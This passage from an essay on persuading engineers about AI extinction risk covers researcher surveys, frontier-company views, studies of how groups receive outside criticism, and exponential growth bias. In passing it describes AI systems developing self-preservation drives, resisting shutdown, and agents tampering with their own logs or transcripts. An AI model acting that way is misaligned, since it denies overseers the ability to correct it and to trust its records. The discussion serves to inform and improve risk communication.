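The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% a little over a year later, which exaggerates how much opinion changed. People tend to give round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as more than half of them answer 10% or higher. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents already had, depending on the wording. The concern is also older than the recent headlines. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5%, the same as in 2016.

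Many of the people who give these answers are optimists. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. In the 2024 data, 34% of respondents wanted global AI development to go faster, 34% wanted it to go slower and 29% favoured the current pace, but 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

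They also worry more about other harms. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% said AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, but 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which 3% named existential risk as their main worry in answer to an open-ended question.

It is odd to put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10% and yet worry more about fake videos. Some respondents presumably think the danger is far off or that somebody else should deal with it. Others may not have meant the 10% very seriously, since writing down a percentage commits them to nothing. The safest reading is that most published researchers don't rule out a catastrophe. Their answers don't show that they expect one or organise their work around it.

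The low response rate makes even that reading uncertain. About 90% of the people AI Impacts emailed did not reply. The true share at or above 10% would be about 5% if all of them would have answered below 10%, and about 95% if all of them would have answered at 10% or above. Neither extreme is likely. Sandkühler and colleagues checked for nonresponse bias in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates. But they could only compare characteristics they knew for people who hadn't replied, and those didn't include views on extinction.

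In a newer, much smaller survey, the technology news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, a few weeks after Coxon's resignation. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. That share is no higher than in AI Impacts' data from 2024, so there is no sign that the alarm of September 2026 transformed opinion. A smaller shift may not have shown up, because the questions differ and even a perfectly random sample of 103 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

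The Cybernews survey also shows why a questionnaire should avoid the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% of respondents thought AGI already existed, while 52% thought it required a fundamental breakthrough, even though they had the same definition and were considering the same systems.

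### Tools and agents

Interviews can show why people hold their views, which percentages alone don't. In early 2022, before ChatGPT, Vael Gates of Stanford University interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from authors at two large machine-learning conferences. Gates presented the arguments for existential risk and recorded their replies. About three-quarters expected AI with general, human-like abilities to arrive eventually, and 22% thought it never would. Of those who expected it, 32% gave a date within 50 years, 40% gave 50 to 200 years, and 18% gave more than 200, with some people giving more than one answer. Most (76%) had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

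Those timelines are now out of date, but the interviews were also used to design a survey. With the help of an AI model, Severin Field extracted the most common objections from transcripts of 42 interviews and rewrote them as nine statements. His survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how far they agreed with each. It went to 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part, again about 10%.

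Field found two clusters of belief. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always switch it off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought researchers should be concerned. These correlations are only tendencies, and plenty of individuals mixed the two views. For example, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% (78% in the abstract) wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% must have agreed with both statements.

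Opinion was divided on several technical questions. Of the respondents, 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge, 37% thought future AI would be a tool without goals, and 35% agreed that people can always turn AI off if it behaves badly. Only 27% thought existing methods could produce AGI, which Field defined as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always switch AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But only 23% of respondents knew the topic well or fairly well, so the 15% amounts to three or four people. Knowledge may lead to worry, but most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in Cambridge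 whose members study these topics because they are already worried. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so that knowledge accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

In the body of the survey paper, 21% of experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, which leaves 16% who knew a little. The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had *heard of* it. At least 37% knew something about the idea, and more had heard the term. The gap between the share who say researchers should be concerned and the share who know the main argument is real, but smaller than the abstract suggests.

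This survey's comparisons between professions are based on very few people. The published breakdown (66.3% academics, 16.3% industry, 9.3% safety researchers) fits 86 answers rather than 111, which would mean about 14 people from industry and 8 from safety research. The industry respondents agreed more than the other groups that catastrophic risks are overstated, but they also disagreed most strongly with the claim that safety work wastes time. This result is worth checking in other surveys, because it suggests that a speaker may not need to convince such people about extinction before asking them to make a system safer.

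### Frontier companies and universities

AI Impacts thinks its latest survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey draws on. Other methods also have trouble reaching these researchers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assembled 272 specialists in AI risk, and only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company.

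Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) got closer with interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

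Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They usually said that it would speed up every other danger, or that AI would improve faster than people could understand and regulate it. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, though technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews. Some participants thought a shortage of computing power would limit this growth. Others thought AI would be able to run experiments well before it could tell which ideas were worth testing.

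We should not read "20 of 25" as 80% of AI researchers, because the interviewers found some participants by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and others through personal contacts. Field also coded the themes alone, and the team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help sort people's positions. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the count.

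The clearest division was between companies and universities. Most researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Both groups had exceptions, including a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

Access to information is one possible explanation. A researcher who had left a frontier company said people inside had watched the technology improve year after year while one objection after another turned out false. If access matters, outsiders should change their minds when the evidence becomes public. The forecasts in AI Impacts' surveys did move 12 years earlier around the release of ChatGPT.

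But people can reach short timelines without inside knowledge. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) in April and May 2026. It asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. Inside access also helps much more with judging timelines than with judging severity. Frontier staff see early how capable the models are and how they misbehave, but nobody has seen what a superintelligence would do.

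Self-selection could produce the same division even if nobody learned anything new. People who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to apply to OpenAI than people who think it is hype, and some participants said that "deep believers" often leave universities for frontier companies. Coxon resigned because he was worried, so the staff who stay may also be calmer than the staff who joined. A company could measure both effects by asking recruits the same questions on their first day and a year later, and by asking those questions of people who resign.

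Sceptics prefer to explain staff beliefs by financial interest. Companies depend on investors, who like to hear that the technology will soon be enormously powerful, and this could well make staff overconfident about progress. Financial interest is a less convincing explanation for why some staff say their employer's product might kill everyone, even allowing for the suspicion that such warnings are a form of marketing.

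Former employees are useful here because they no longer draw a salary from the company, though some may still own shares. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that is worried about AI, filmed interviews with 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and has published 12 of them. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda, who still works at Google DeepMind, puts it at 10% or more. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts and admits that they are unrepresentative, so the interviews show only that some people still fear extinction after leaving a company.

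Academics have interests too, and some may keep quiet about a risk they take seriously. One frontier researcher told Field and colleagues that people at universities avoid the subject for fear of losing funding, and a PhD student said that anyone who raises it risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot".

Twenty-five interviews cannot show how much of the difference over timelines comes from access and how much from self-selection. Both probably contribute. The four former frontier researchers held mixed views on how clear the path is, which suggests that access is not the full explanation, but four people are weak evidence. The gap in access may also grow, since 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to reserve more of their best research systems for internal use.

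The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a different pattern in *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 book about the guidance of nuclear missiles. The engineers who estimated the missiles' accuracy knew how shaky their figures were. Officials who relied on the missiles but had no part in the calculations trusted the figures. Critics far from the programme, including people who preferred bombers, doubted them. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because doubt, plotted against distance from the making of the knowledge, dips in the middle.

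The trough does not fit beliefs about rapid AI progress very well. Doubt mostly rises with distance from the work of building the models, though the superforecasters are an exception. The researchers who make the models seem to have the fewest doubts, and academics have more. Portfolio reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading companies do, and that the public expects less than the experts on 71% of the forecasts.

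It may fit beliefs about control better. In Field's survey, safety researchers gave "we can always turn off our AIs" an average of 1.29 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, while industry respondents gave it 2.71 and academics 2.93. But those safety researchers were mostly research fellows, and probably few of them had built the systems. Managers and product engineers who depend on a model they didn't train belong in MacKenzie's trough, but none of these surveys measured them separately. The people who build a model don't always doubt it, either. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who studied climate modellers, argued in 2005 that some had become too attached to their models to see the weaknesses clearly.

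### Ordinary software engineers

None of these surveys targeted the people who maintain payment systems or hospital records. Field's industry group comes closest, but it has only about 14 people, all of whom work in AI. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of them every year and has asked whether they trust the output of AI tools and whether AI threatens their jobs. An engineer who distrusts the code an AI model writes may conclude that superintelligence is far away, or may worry about what happens when companies give such a model more power. An employer can't learn which from these surveys, so they have to ask their engineers.

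### A questionnaire for one team

A team can answer the following questions in about ten minutes, before anybody gives a talk.

1. In what year will there be a 50% chance that AI can do every task in your job as well as you can, for less money? You may answer "never".
2. Can improvements to today's methods achieve that, or will it take a breakthrough nobody has made yet?
3. Some people argue that a very capable AI system would resist a shutdown even if nobody programmed it to. What is their reasoning? You may answer "don't know".
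4. Which step do you doubt most: that AI will far exceed human abilities, that it will pursue aims its designers did not intend, or that people will be unable to stop it? You may answer "none" or "all".
5. How likely is it that AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work will exist by 2050?
6. If it does exist by then, how likely is it to cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's power?
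7. If you had ten free working days next quarter, how many would you spend on reducing that risk, and what would you do?

The first two questions concern timelines. Someone who answers "2090" and thinks today's methods are enough may be underestimating the pace of improvement, so evidence about the trend is worth showing (see "Explaining exponential growth to people who know the mathematics"). If someone answers "2090" because they think a breakthrough is missing, a steep graph won't address that objection. The speaker should ask what the methods lack and what result would change the engineer's mind. With an engineer who answers "2030", the speaker can skip the graph.

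Questions 3 and 4 test whether people know the mechanism by asking them to explain it, because an explanation is much harder to fake than agreement. Anyone who writes "don't know", or describes a robot that hates people, needs to hear the argument from the beginning. Someone who explains the mechanism accurately and then names a weak step should hear only about that step, and might be right that it is weak. The speaker can prepare by studying the objections that Gates's interviewees raised.

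Severity takes two questions because a single figure hides too much. If S is the arrival of superintelligence by 2050 and X is the catastrophe it might cause, then

P(S and X) = P(S) × P(X | S)

Suppose two engineers both put the overall risk at 5%. The first thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 50% chance of ending badly. The second is certain it will arrive and thinks it has a 5% chance of ending badly. Evidence of rapid progress could raise the first engineer's estimate a great deal but would not change the second's. The second needs to examine how hard such a system is to control. Someone who gives a high answer to question 6 but can't explain the mechanism in question 3 probably got the figure from colleagues, and needs to hear the argument as much as a sceptic does.

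The last question is about priority. An engineer who puts the danger at 30% but would spend no days working on it has the same problem as the one who never moved the logs. The written part of her answer may show whether she lacks a task, the time for it or any hope that it would help. Another engineer may put the danger at 1% and still offer four days, because tighter permissions and better logs are good engineering anyway. The speaker should talk to him about permissions and logs.

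Somebody outside the team's chain of command should collect the answers, without names or job titles, since a title can identify a person in a team of twelve. The organiser should look at each person's set of answers before calculating any averages. If half the team expects superintelligence by 2035 and the other half says never, an average won't reflect anyone's view. Counting the people who did not reply also helps. On a team of twelve, the organiser can ask everyone again, say that sceptical answers are just as welcome, and get most of them to respond, which AI Impacts could not do with the nearly 20,000 people it contacted.

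## Choosing who delivers the warning

The history of earlier warnings doesn't show whether professions resist outsiders because they are outsiders or because they tend to know less. Psychologists have tried to separate the two explanations by giving people the same criticism and changing only the speaker. They usually find that people resist criticism of their group more when it comes from an outsider than when it comes from a member. They call this the intergroup sensitivity effect.

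### The same words from different speakers

*It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson, 2002) reports an experiment in which Australians read a script where a speaker either praised or criticised Australia. Some were told the speaker was Australian, others that the speaker was foreign. They tolerated criticism from the Australian surprisingly well but became defensive when it came from the foreigner. University students reacted the same way to criticism of students.

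People can react very differently to the same criticism depending on who delivers it. In *It's ok if we say it, but no-one else can* (University of Queensland, 2004), the psychologist Matthew Hornsey showed Australians an interview in which the speaker called them racist and uncultured. Only 5% of readers strongly disagreed when the speaker was supposedly Australian, compared with half when the speaker was supposedly English.

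*Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (Hornsey and Imani, 2004) tested whether readers were defensive toward an English critic because they assumed the critic knew little about Australia. Readers were just as defensive toward a foreigner who had lived and worked in Australia for several years as toward one who had never been there. They cared mainly about whether the critic meant to be constructive, and they suspected foreigners of bad motives. Experience mattered only for Australian critics, who could get a worse reception if they lacked it.

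Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor (2013), in *Shooting the messenger*, found that the quality of an argument affected how people responded to a critic from their own group but not to one from outside it. This is a reason to prefer insiders even if the aim is accurate belief rather than agreement. Accurate belief requires listeners to treat strong arguments differently from weak ones, and in this experiment they did so only when the speaker was an insider.

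An audience may not become more receptive to an outsider's warning with time. A message from a distrusted speaker can become more persuasive later, because people sometimes remember what was said but forget who said it. Hiew and Hornsey (2010), in *Does time reduce resistance to out‐group critics?*, looked for this effect among students who had read criticism of their faculty area. Three to four weeks later, the students remembered little of the criticism, but the outsider's disadvantage had not significantly decreased, though it may have shrunk by an amount too small for the experiment to detect. The students' extra bias against the critic's faculty did fade.

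*The intergroup sensitivity effect in mergers and acquisitions* (Liang, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) studied the question in a workplace setting. Participants imagined working for Sun Group, a large retailer that had just bought a small company called Moon Group. During a coffee break, a colleague named Alex complains that the culture at Sun Group is bad and its leadership could be better. Alex comes from Sun Group in one version and from Moon Group in the other.

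In the first experiment, with 452 people, participants rated their negative reactions to the criticism on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.71 when Alex came from Sun Group and 3.49 when Alex came from Moon Group. Psychologists express such a gap as Cohen's d:

d = difference between the two averages ÷ standard deviation of the answers

The effect size here (d) was 0.71. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person who heard the outsider has about a 69% chance of reacting more negatively than a random person who heard the insider, where 50% would mean no effect. In the second experiment, with 587 people, the averages were 2.86 and 3.18, which gives a d of 0.28 and a chance of about 58%. In the other 42% or so of such pairs, the person who heard the outsider would react less negatively.

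The second experiment also tested a remedy. Some participants read that the chief executive had promised a great future if staff were open to Moon Group's fresh perspectives. Others read that the purchase was meant to help the company grow in new markets. The appeal to openness made no clear difference, so an executive may achieve little by asking everyone to keep an open mind when introducing an outside speaker.

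These experiments have weaknesses. Alex said "our workplace" as an insider and "your workplace" as an outsider, and the pronoun alone could explain part of the gap. The team also left out an earlier, inconclusive experiment in which many people had failed a comprehension check. Finally, participants were paid half a dollar to imagine a merger, and people going through a real one may behave differently.

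On average, participants rated Moon Group's Alex at about 4 out of 5 as a member of their own organisation, but they still resisted the criticism. A speaker can share an employer with the audience and still be treated as an outsider. At a frontier AI company, the engineers who train models could easily see a colleague from the safety team that way.

### Defending the group or enforcing a rule

The obvious explanation is that people defend their own group, and some will give up time to do it. In *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre told students at the University of Wyoming that a fellow student, or a student at a rival university in Colorado, had complained about a lack of culture and diversity among Wyoming students. The students had five minutes to divide between writing a reply and solving anagrams. They spent an average of 90 seconds replying to the fellow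 student and 129 seconds replying to the outsider, and they solved fewer anagrams when the critic was an outsider.

The students agreed with the comment about equally whether it came from an insider or an outsider. But 21% of those who answered the outsider criticised the commenter personally, compared with 3% of those who answered the insider. In a later experiment, the researchers offered a lottery ticket for each anagram, and the difference in writing time was no longer significant. People may indulge their annoyance less when it means giving something up.

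People also object to outside criticism of groups they don't belong to, so group defence can't be the whole explanation. In *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, Thürmer and McCrea (2021) preregistered the prediction that only members of the criticised group would give something up to punish an outsider. Instead, uninvolved bystanders reacted against outside critics even more strongly than members did. Thürmer and McCrea concluded that people are also enforcing a norm, roughly that you may criticise only your own group.

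They also warned that most of the classic experiments had too few participants, so some of the early differences may be exaggerated. But the effect has held up in larger studies. In a conference summary, Thürmer and McCrea report that it appeared in two preregistered experiments with 1,459 and 828 participants.

Thürmer, McCrea and Beck (2025), in *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures*, repeated the test with 2,207 people in Canada, China and Japan. Each participant read four comments of about 60 words describing people from the participant's own country or another country as difficult to work with. Participants then decided how many lottery tickets the commenter deserved, up to 12, and received half that number themselves, so anyone who punished a commenter also lost tickets.

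In all three countries, people resisted outside criticism of their own nation more than the same criticism from a compatriot. The effects were modest, with d = 0.32 for how constructive the comment seemed and d = 0.20 for the tickets. They are not strictly comparable with those from the merger experiments because they compare ratings made by the same person.

Canadians and Japanese also objected as bystanders, for example when someone from China criticised people from a third country. Chinese bystanders found such comments less constructive and more threatening, but they did not think significantly worse of the commenter or withhold tickets. The Chinese results fit group defence better, while the Canadian and Japanese results fit a norm against criticising other groups. Both motives probably exist in any large company. If an outside speaker accuses the researchers who train a model of recklessness,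 the product engineers in the audience may also take offence, even though the speaker has not accused them.

### From criticising people to warning about machines

These results may not apply to technical staff, because the participants were mostly students and members of the public. Engineers appear in the merger study only in a made-up example, where they resent design suggestions from the marketing department.

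A warning about a machine can also be easier to check than criticism of a group. An engineer can find out in an afternoon whether an agent can write to the storage that holds its own logs, but no reader could have checked a judgement of people such as "Australians are uncultured". Argument quality may therefore help an outsider much more with engineers than it did in the laboratory. Software companies routinely pay strangers to report security flaws, and their engineers fix them. The norm explanation fits this practice well, because the company has invited the criticism.

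Warnings about AI often combine a claim about risk with an accusation about character, as when Coxon said the companies were "gambling with our lives". Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2021), in *Don't tell me about my moral failures but motivate me to improve*, asked employees to recall times when somebody at work had criticised either their competence or their morality. Those who recalled criticism of their competence thought better of the critic, felt more motivated to improve and more often said they had changed their behaviour than those who recalled criticism of their morality. This was true whether the critic was an insider or an outsider.

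People were recalling different incidents, so the comparison is rough. Someone accused of dishonesty may have had less to fix than someone accused of sloppy work, or more to lose by admitting it. Still, a speaker loses nothing by criticizing the work instead of the engineer's character. An engineer can act on "these permissions are too broad" but can only be hurt by "you people don't care whether we live".

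*Who says we are bad people?* (2010) reports that people can be surprisingly responsive to outside criticism, particularly when doing nothing might make others think badly of them. A campaigner who wants a company to change its behaviour could reasonably use moral pressure for this reason. But such pressure works through engineers' concern for their reputation, so it is a poor way to help them judge whether a warning is true.

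The audience matters as well. *Keeping it in-house* (Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2005) found that people thought it less appropriate for members to criticise their group in front of outsiders. In *Keeping it to Ourselves*, the insider's advantage disappeared when the critic addressed a large public audience. Coxon's reception does not fit this pattern very well. He made his warning public, and at least one former colleague called that a good thing, perhaps because many of his former colleagues already agreed with him. An insider who wants unconvinced colleagues to listen should probably speak to them before speaking to a newspaper.

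### When the speaker is in charge

A chief executive belongs to the company, but staff may not treat his warning as an insider's, because he decides who gets promoted and may own a large part of the business.

A speaker's standing in the field, authority over the listener and financial interest affect the audience differently. Standing gives people a reason to trust the speaker on points they can't check. Authority gets everyone to attend and can free up time for the work, but it also makes disagreement risky, so nobody can tell whether an employee who agrees is actually convinced. A financial interest is a reason for doubt, unless the speaker is arguing against it. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read a convicted criminal's opinions about the courts. He persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that courts should have less power, but he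 was very persuasive when he argued that they should have more.

OpenAI's board had more authority than anyone else in the company when it removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no example. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had removed Altman, signed it too. Altman returned in less than a week.

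People still dispute whether the board acted because of safety, though many assumed it had. Emmett Shear, briefly the interim chief executive, said there had been no specific disagreement about safety, and a law firm that reviewed the decision later attributed it to a breakdown in trust. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

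The staff's motives are just as hard to establish. Many held equity, and a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was at risk if the company collapsed. Many also trusted Altman and were angry at directors they hardly knew. The independent directors had no equity, so nobody could accuse them of acting for money, but this helped them little because they had not given the staff a reason that anyone could examine. If safety did play a part, the board failed to communicate it, so the letter is not evidence of how staff would have received a well-explained warning.

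In September 2026, Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Dario Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined them, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Jakub Pachocki, who also called for caution, is technically qualified to judge the trend, but he shares OpenAI's interests.

The order of events suggests that these leaders may have been responding to their staff's alarm at least as much as causing it. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been meeting to discuss the danger since July, after the Hugging Face break-in. Coxon resigned on a Tuesday, and workers then urged their executives to pause development. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote on the Friday that he was worried AI would kill everyone, and Amodei's essay came out the next day. Roy Bahat, who runs the investment firm Bloomberg Beta,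 said that sober researchers inside the companies who had prided themselves on being even-handed were "now sounding terrified".

Outside the companies, some people called the essay marketing, an old complaint about such warnings. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of the danger of misuse, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In October 2023 Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to get rules that would hurt their open-source competitors. Yann LeCun made a similar accusation against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

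The charge is plausible, though limited. A company about to sell shares may gain if investors think its product could become powerful enough to end civilisation, and a firm with a large legal department can more easily comply with strict rules.

Marketing does not explain why some AI executives warned about AI when they had nothing to sell. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded. Amodei was writing about accidents in AI systems five years before he started Anthropic. Hinton left Google before he began warning the public, and some former employees are more worried than the executives. Warning that your product might kill people is also a risky way to attract customers, and it invites investigations. Some executives probably believe the warning and also find it convenient.

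When staff have to take an executive's word, as with unpublished results, it helps to look at what he is giving up. In a staff meeting that September, Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down if rival companies did too. That condition may be sensible, because a company that slows down alone could be overtaken, but OpenAI gives up nothing until its rivals accept. In his essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work within the company, whatever its rivals did. That is a real concession, though a much smaller one than slowing down.

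### A peer, an expert, an executive or a pair

Suppose the manager of the hypothetical engineer who never moved the logs wants someone to explain to the team why AI agents might tamper with their own records and where this could lead.

An engineer from a neighbouring team is a good choice to give the first half of that talk. She can show the team its own storage settings, and nobody will suspect her of wanting to harm the company. If her argument is weak, her colleagues are likely to notice. Researchers also seem to prefer written arguments by other researchers (see "Choosing material, running the session and testing its effect").

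Not every colleague counts as a peer, though. Liang and colleagues review earlier experiments in which employees resisted criticism from newcomers more than from long-serving colleagues. Tarrant and Campbell, in *Responses to within‐group criticism*, found that members who had broken the group's norms were received worse when they criticised it. Somebody who joined last month from a campaigning nonprofit, or who is known for ignoring code reviews, has little of the insider's advantage. A peer should also talk about the system and leave out whoever built it. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* describes earlier research in which personal criticism upset people more when it came from their own group.

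The peer is most likely to fail in the second half of the talk, because she may know the storage system well but understand the argument about superintelligence poorly. The sign of this is that the team agrees to fix the permissions but nobody can explain why a more capable agent would be harder to contain. She may also soften the message to stay on good terms with people she eats lunch with. If a colleague later describes the talk as "just a reminder about logging", she probably softened it.

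An outside expert has usually heard the objections before and can say things that would be awkward for an employee. He fails when the audience starts judging him instead of his claim, which shows in their questions. A question like "What happens if the agent can't reach the network?" means they are considering the claim. One question like "Have you ever shipped anything?" is normal, and the answer may be relevant, but if most of the questions are about him, the audience has stopped considering the warning.

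Liang and colleagues list several things that have helped outside critics in experiments, such as praising something the group does well and admitting that their own group has a similar problem. Concrete wording also helps. "Italians talk loudly" is received better than "Italians are noisy", and by the same logic "this agent edited its transcript in three of forty runs" should be received better than "your agents are deceptive". In *A Further Examination of the Intergroup Sensitivity Effect*, Tan (2016) adds that outsiders meet less resistance when they say "we" and appeal to a group they share with the audience. A professor of machine learning can honestly say "we" to engineers at OpenAI, but a lobbyist would sound false.

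The expert should also be willing to admit mistakes. An engineer who knows the system may point out that the attack the expert describes is impossible on it, and engineers will be right to distrust an expert who can't concede this.

An executive is the best person to change what the team works on. With one sentence, he can give the engineer with the logs two free weeks and a manager who will ask about the work. But if he also presents the argument, people who think it is wrong may keep quiet, so he is the worst person to find out what the team believes. The clearest sign that they are holding back is silence in the meeting followed by a burst of objections in private chats. A less striking sign is that next quarter's plan looks the same as the last, and the staff will then reasonably conclude that he did not mean what he said.

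None of the experiments described here tested two speakers together, so the case for a pair is an inference. A peer and an outside expert can each cover the part that the other would explain badly. The peer shows the flaw in the team's own system, and the expert explains what similar flaws could mean in far more capable ones. This goes wrong if the peer seems to be there only to vouch for the expert. The team will then address every question to the peer, or ask her later what she really thinks. The speakers can make this less likely by working out beforehand where they disagree and saying so in front of everyone.

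The pair could also be two experts with different conclusions, such as one who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and another who puts it far below 1%. This suits a team whose questionnaires show that its members know the argument but are divided over it. Each speaker should name the step in the argument where they disagree and the evidence that would change their mind. When this format fails, it is usually because the event turns into a contest, and the next day people can say who debated better but not what the two disagreed about.

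The peer and the outside expert are the better pair to warn the team with the logs, because its members disagree more about whether the argument applies to their storage system than about the argument itself. The executive should stay out of that discussion and join once the team has decided what needs fixing, to say which launch can wait.

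## Explaining exponential growth to people who know the mathematics

The talk to the team with the logs depends on a claim about how quickly AI agents are improving. A storage flaw that today's agents seldom exploit matters more if next year's agents can manage tasks ten times as long. Speakers usually support this claim with a graph of exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by a constant factor in each period, and they often give the doubling time.

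An engineer who understands the mathematics of exponential growth may still be unconcerned by a graph of it. They may have estimated by eye where the doublings lead and guessed far too low, or they may have calculated the result correctly but doubt that the doublings will continue.

### Guessing at ten doublings

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity becomes when it grows by a constant factor per period. The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria documented it in 1975. A simplified version of their model describes what a person believes the quantity will be at time t:

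b(t) = κ(1 + ρ)^(βt)

Here κ is the starting amount, ρ is the growth rate per period, and β measures the bias. Someone with β = 1 estimates growth accurately, and someone with β below 1 underestimates it. We can read β as the share of the doublings that a person takes into account.

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested 459 students at Swiss universities on 25 and 26 March 2020, when Switzerland had closed its schools and most of its shops because of Covid-19. They excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and asked everyone to answer without a calculator. In their scenario, 974 people in a country have an infectious disease. They asked 227 of the students how many people would have it after 30 days, telling some that the number grows by 26% a day and the others that it doubles every 3 days.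 Both rates give about a million cases.

The median answer was 15,000 among students who saw the growth rate and 256,000 among those who saw the doubling time. Solving the model for β gives

β = ln(b(t) ÷ κ) ÷ (t × ln(1 + ρ))

For the growth-rate group this is ln(15,000 ÷ 974) ÷ (30 × ln 1.26), or 2.73 ÷ 6.93, which is about 0.39. For the doubling-time group it is 5.57 ÷ 6.93, or about 0.80. The number doubles ten times in the 30 days, so the median student took account of about four doublings in the growth-rate group and eight in the doubling-time group. The doubling-time group's median answer, 256,000, is exactly 1,000 doubled eight times, so some students probably rounded 974 up to 1,000 and stopped two doublings short.

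β is not a fixed trait, even for the same people. When the disease grew by only 9% a day, or doubled every 8 days, the true answer was about 13,000 and the medians were 5,000 and 15,000. Those answers correspond to a β of about 0.63 and 1.05, so the students who saw the doubling time had no bias worth worrying about.

Knowing about the bias did not remove it. At the end of the experiment, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group said that most other participants had answered too low. The question itself may have suggested this to them, but the news that month had already given them plenty of reason to think of it.

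The students underestimated the effect of slower growth by even more. Cutting the daily rate from 26% to 9% would prevent about 985,000 cases in 30 days, but the median answers were 8,600 and 82,000. *Intuition and exponential growth*, a later analysis of the same 227 students, compares these answers with the difference between each student's own forecasts for fast and slow growth. Students who had not yet made the forecasts typically answered with only 37% of that difference in the growth-rate group and 14% in the doubling-time group. For those who had made the forecasts first, the figures were 69% and 81%. A speaker who wants engineers to judge the effect of a slowdown should therefore ask them to forecast both fast and slow growth before asking about the difference.

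Schonger and Sele gave the remaining 232 students the same scenario but asked when the country would reach a million cases. With doubling times, the median answers were 30 days for fast growth, 80 days for slow growth and 50 days gained by slowing it, all correct. With growth rates, the medians were 30, 90 and 60. Unlike 30 days, 80 days is not an easy guess, but people who know the doubling time and are asked when a number will be reached can count the doublings needed.

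### Does technical training help?

In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), researchers at Vilnius University compared 48 computer science students with 47 foreign language students. Everyone saw a chart of invented Covid-19 cases in three countries. Half the charts had a linear axis and half had a logarithmic one, on which each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000).

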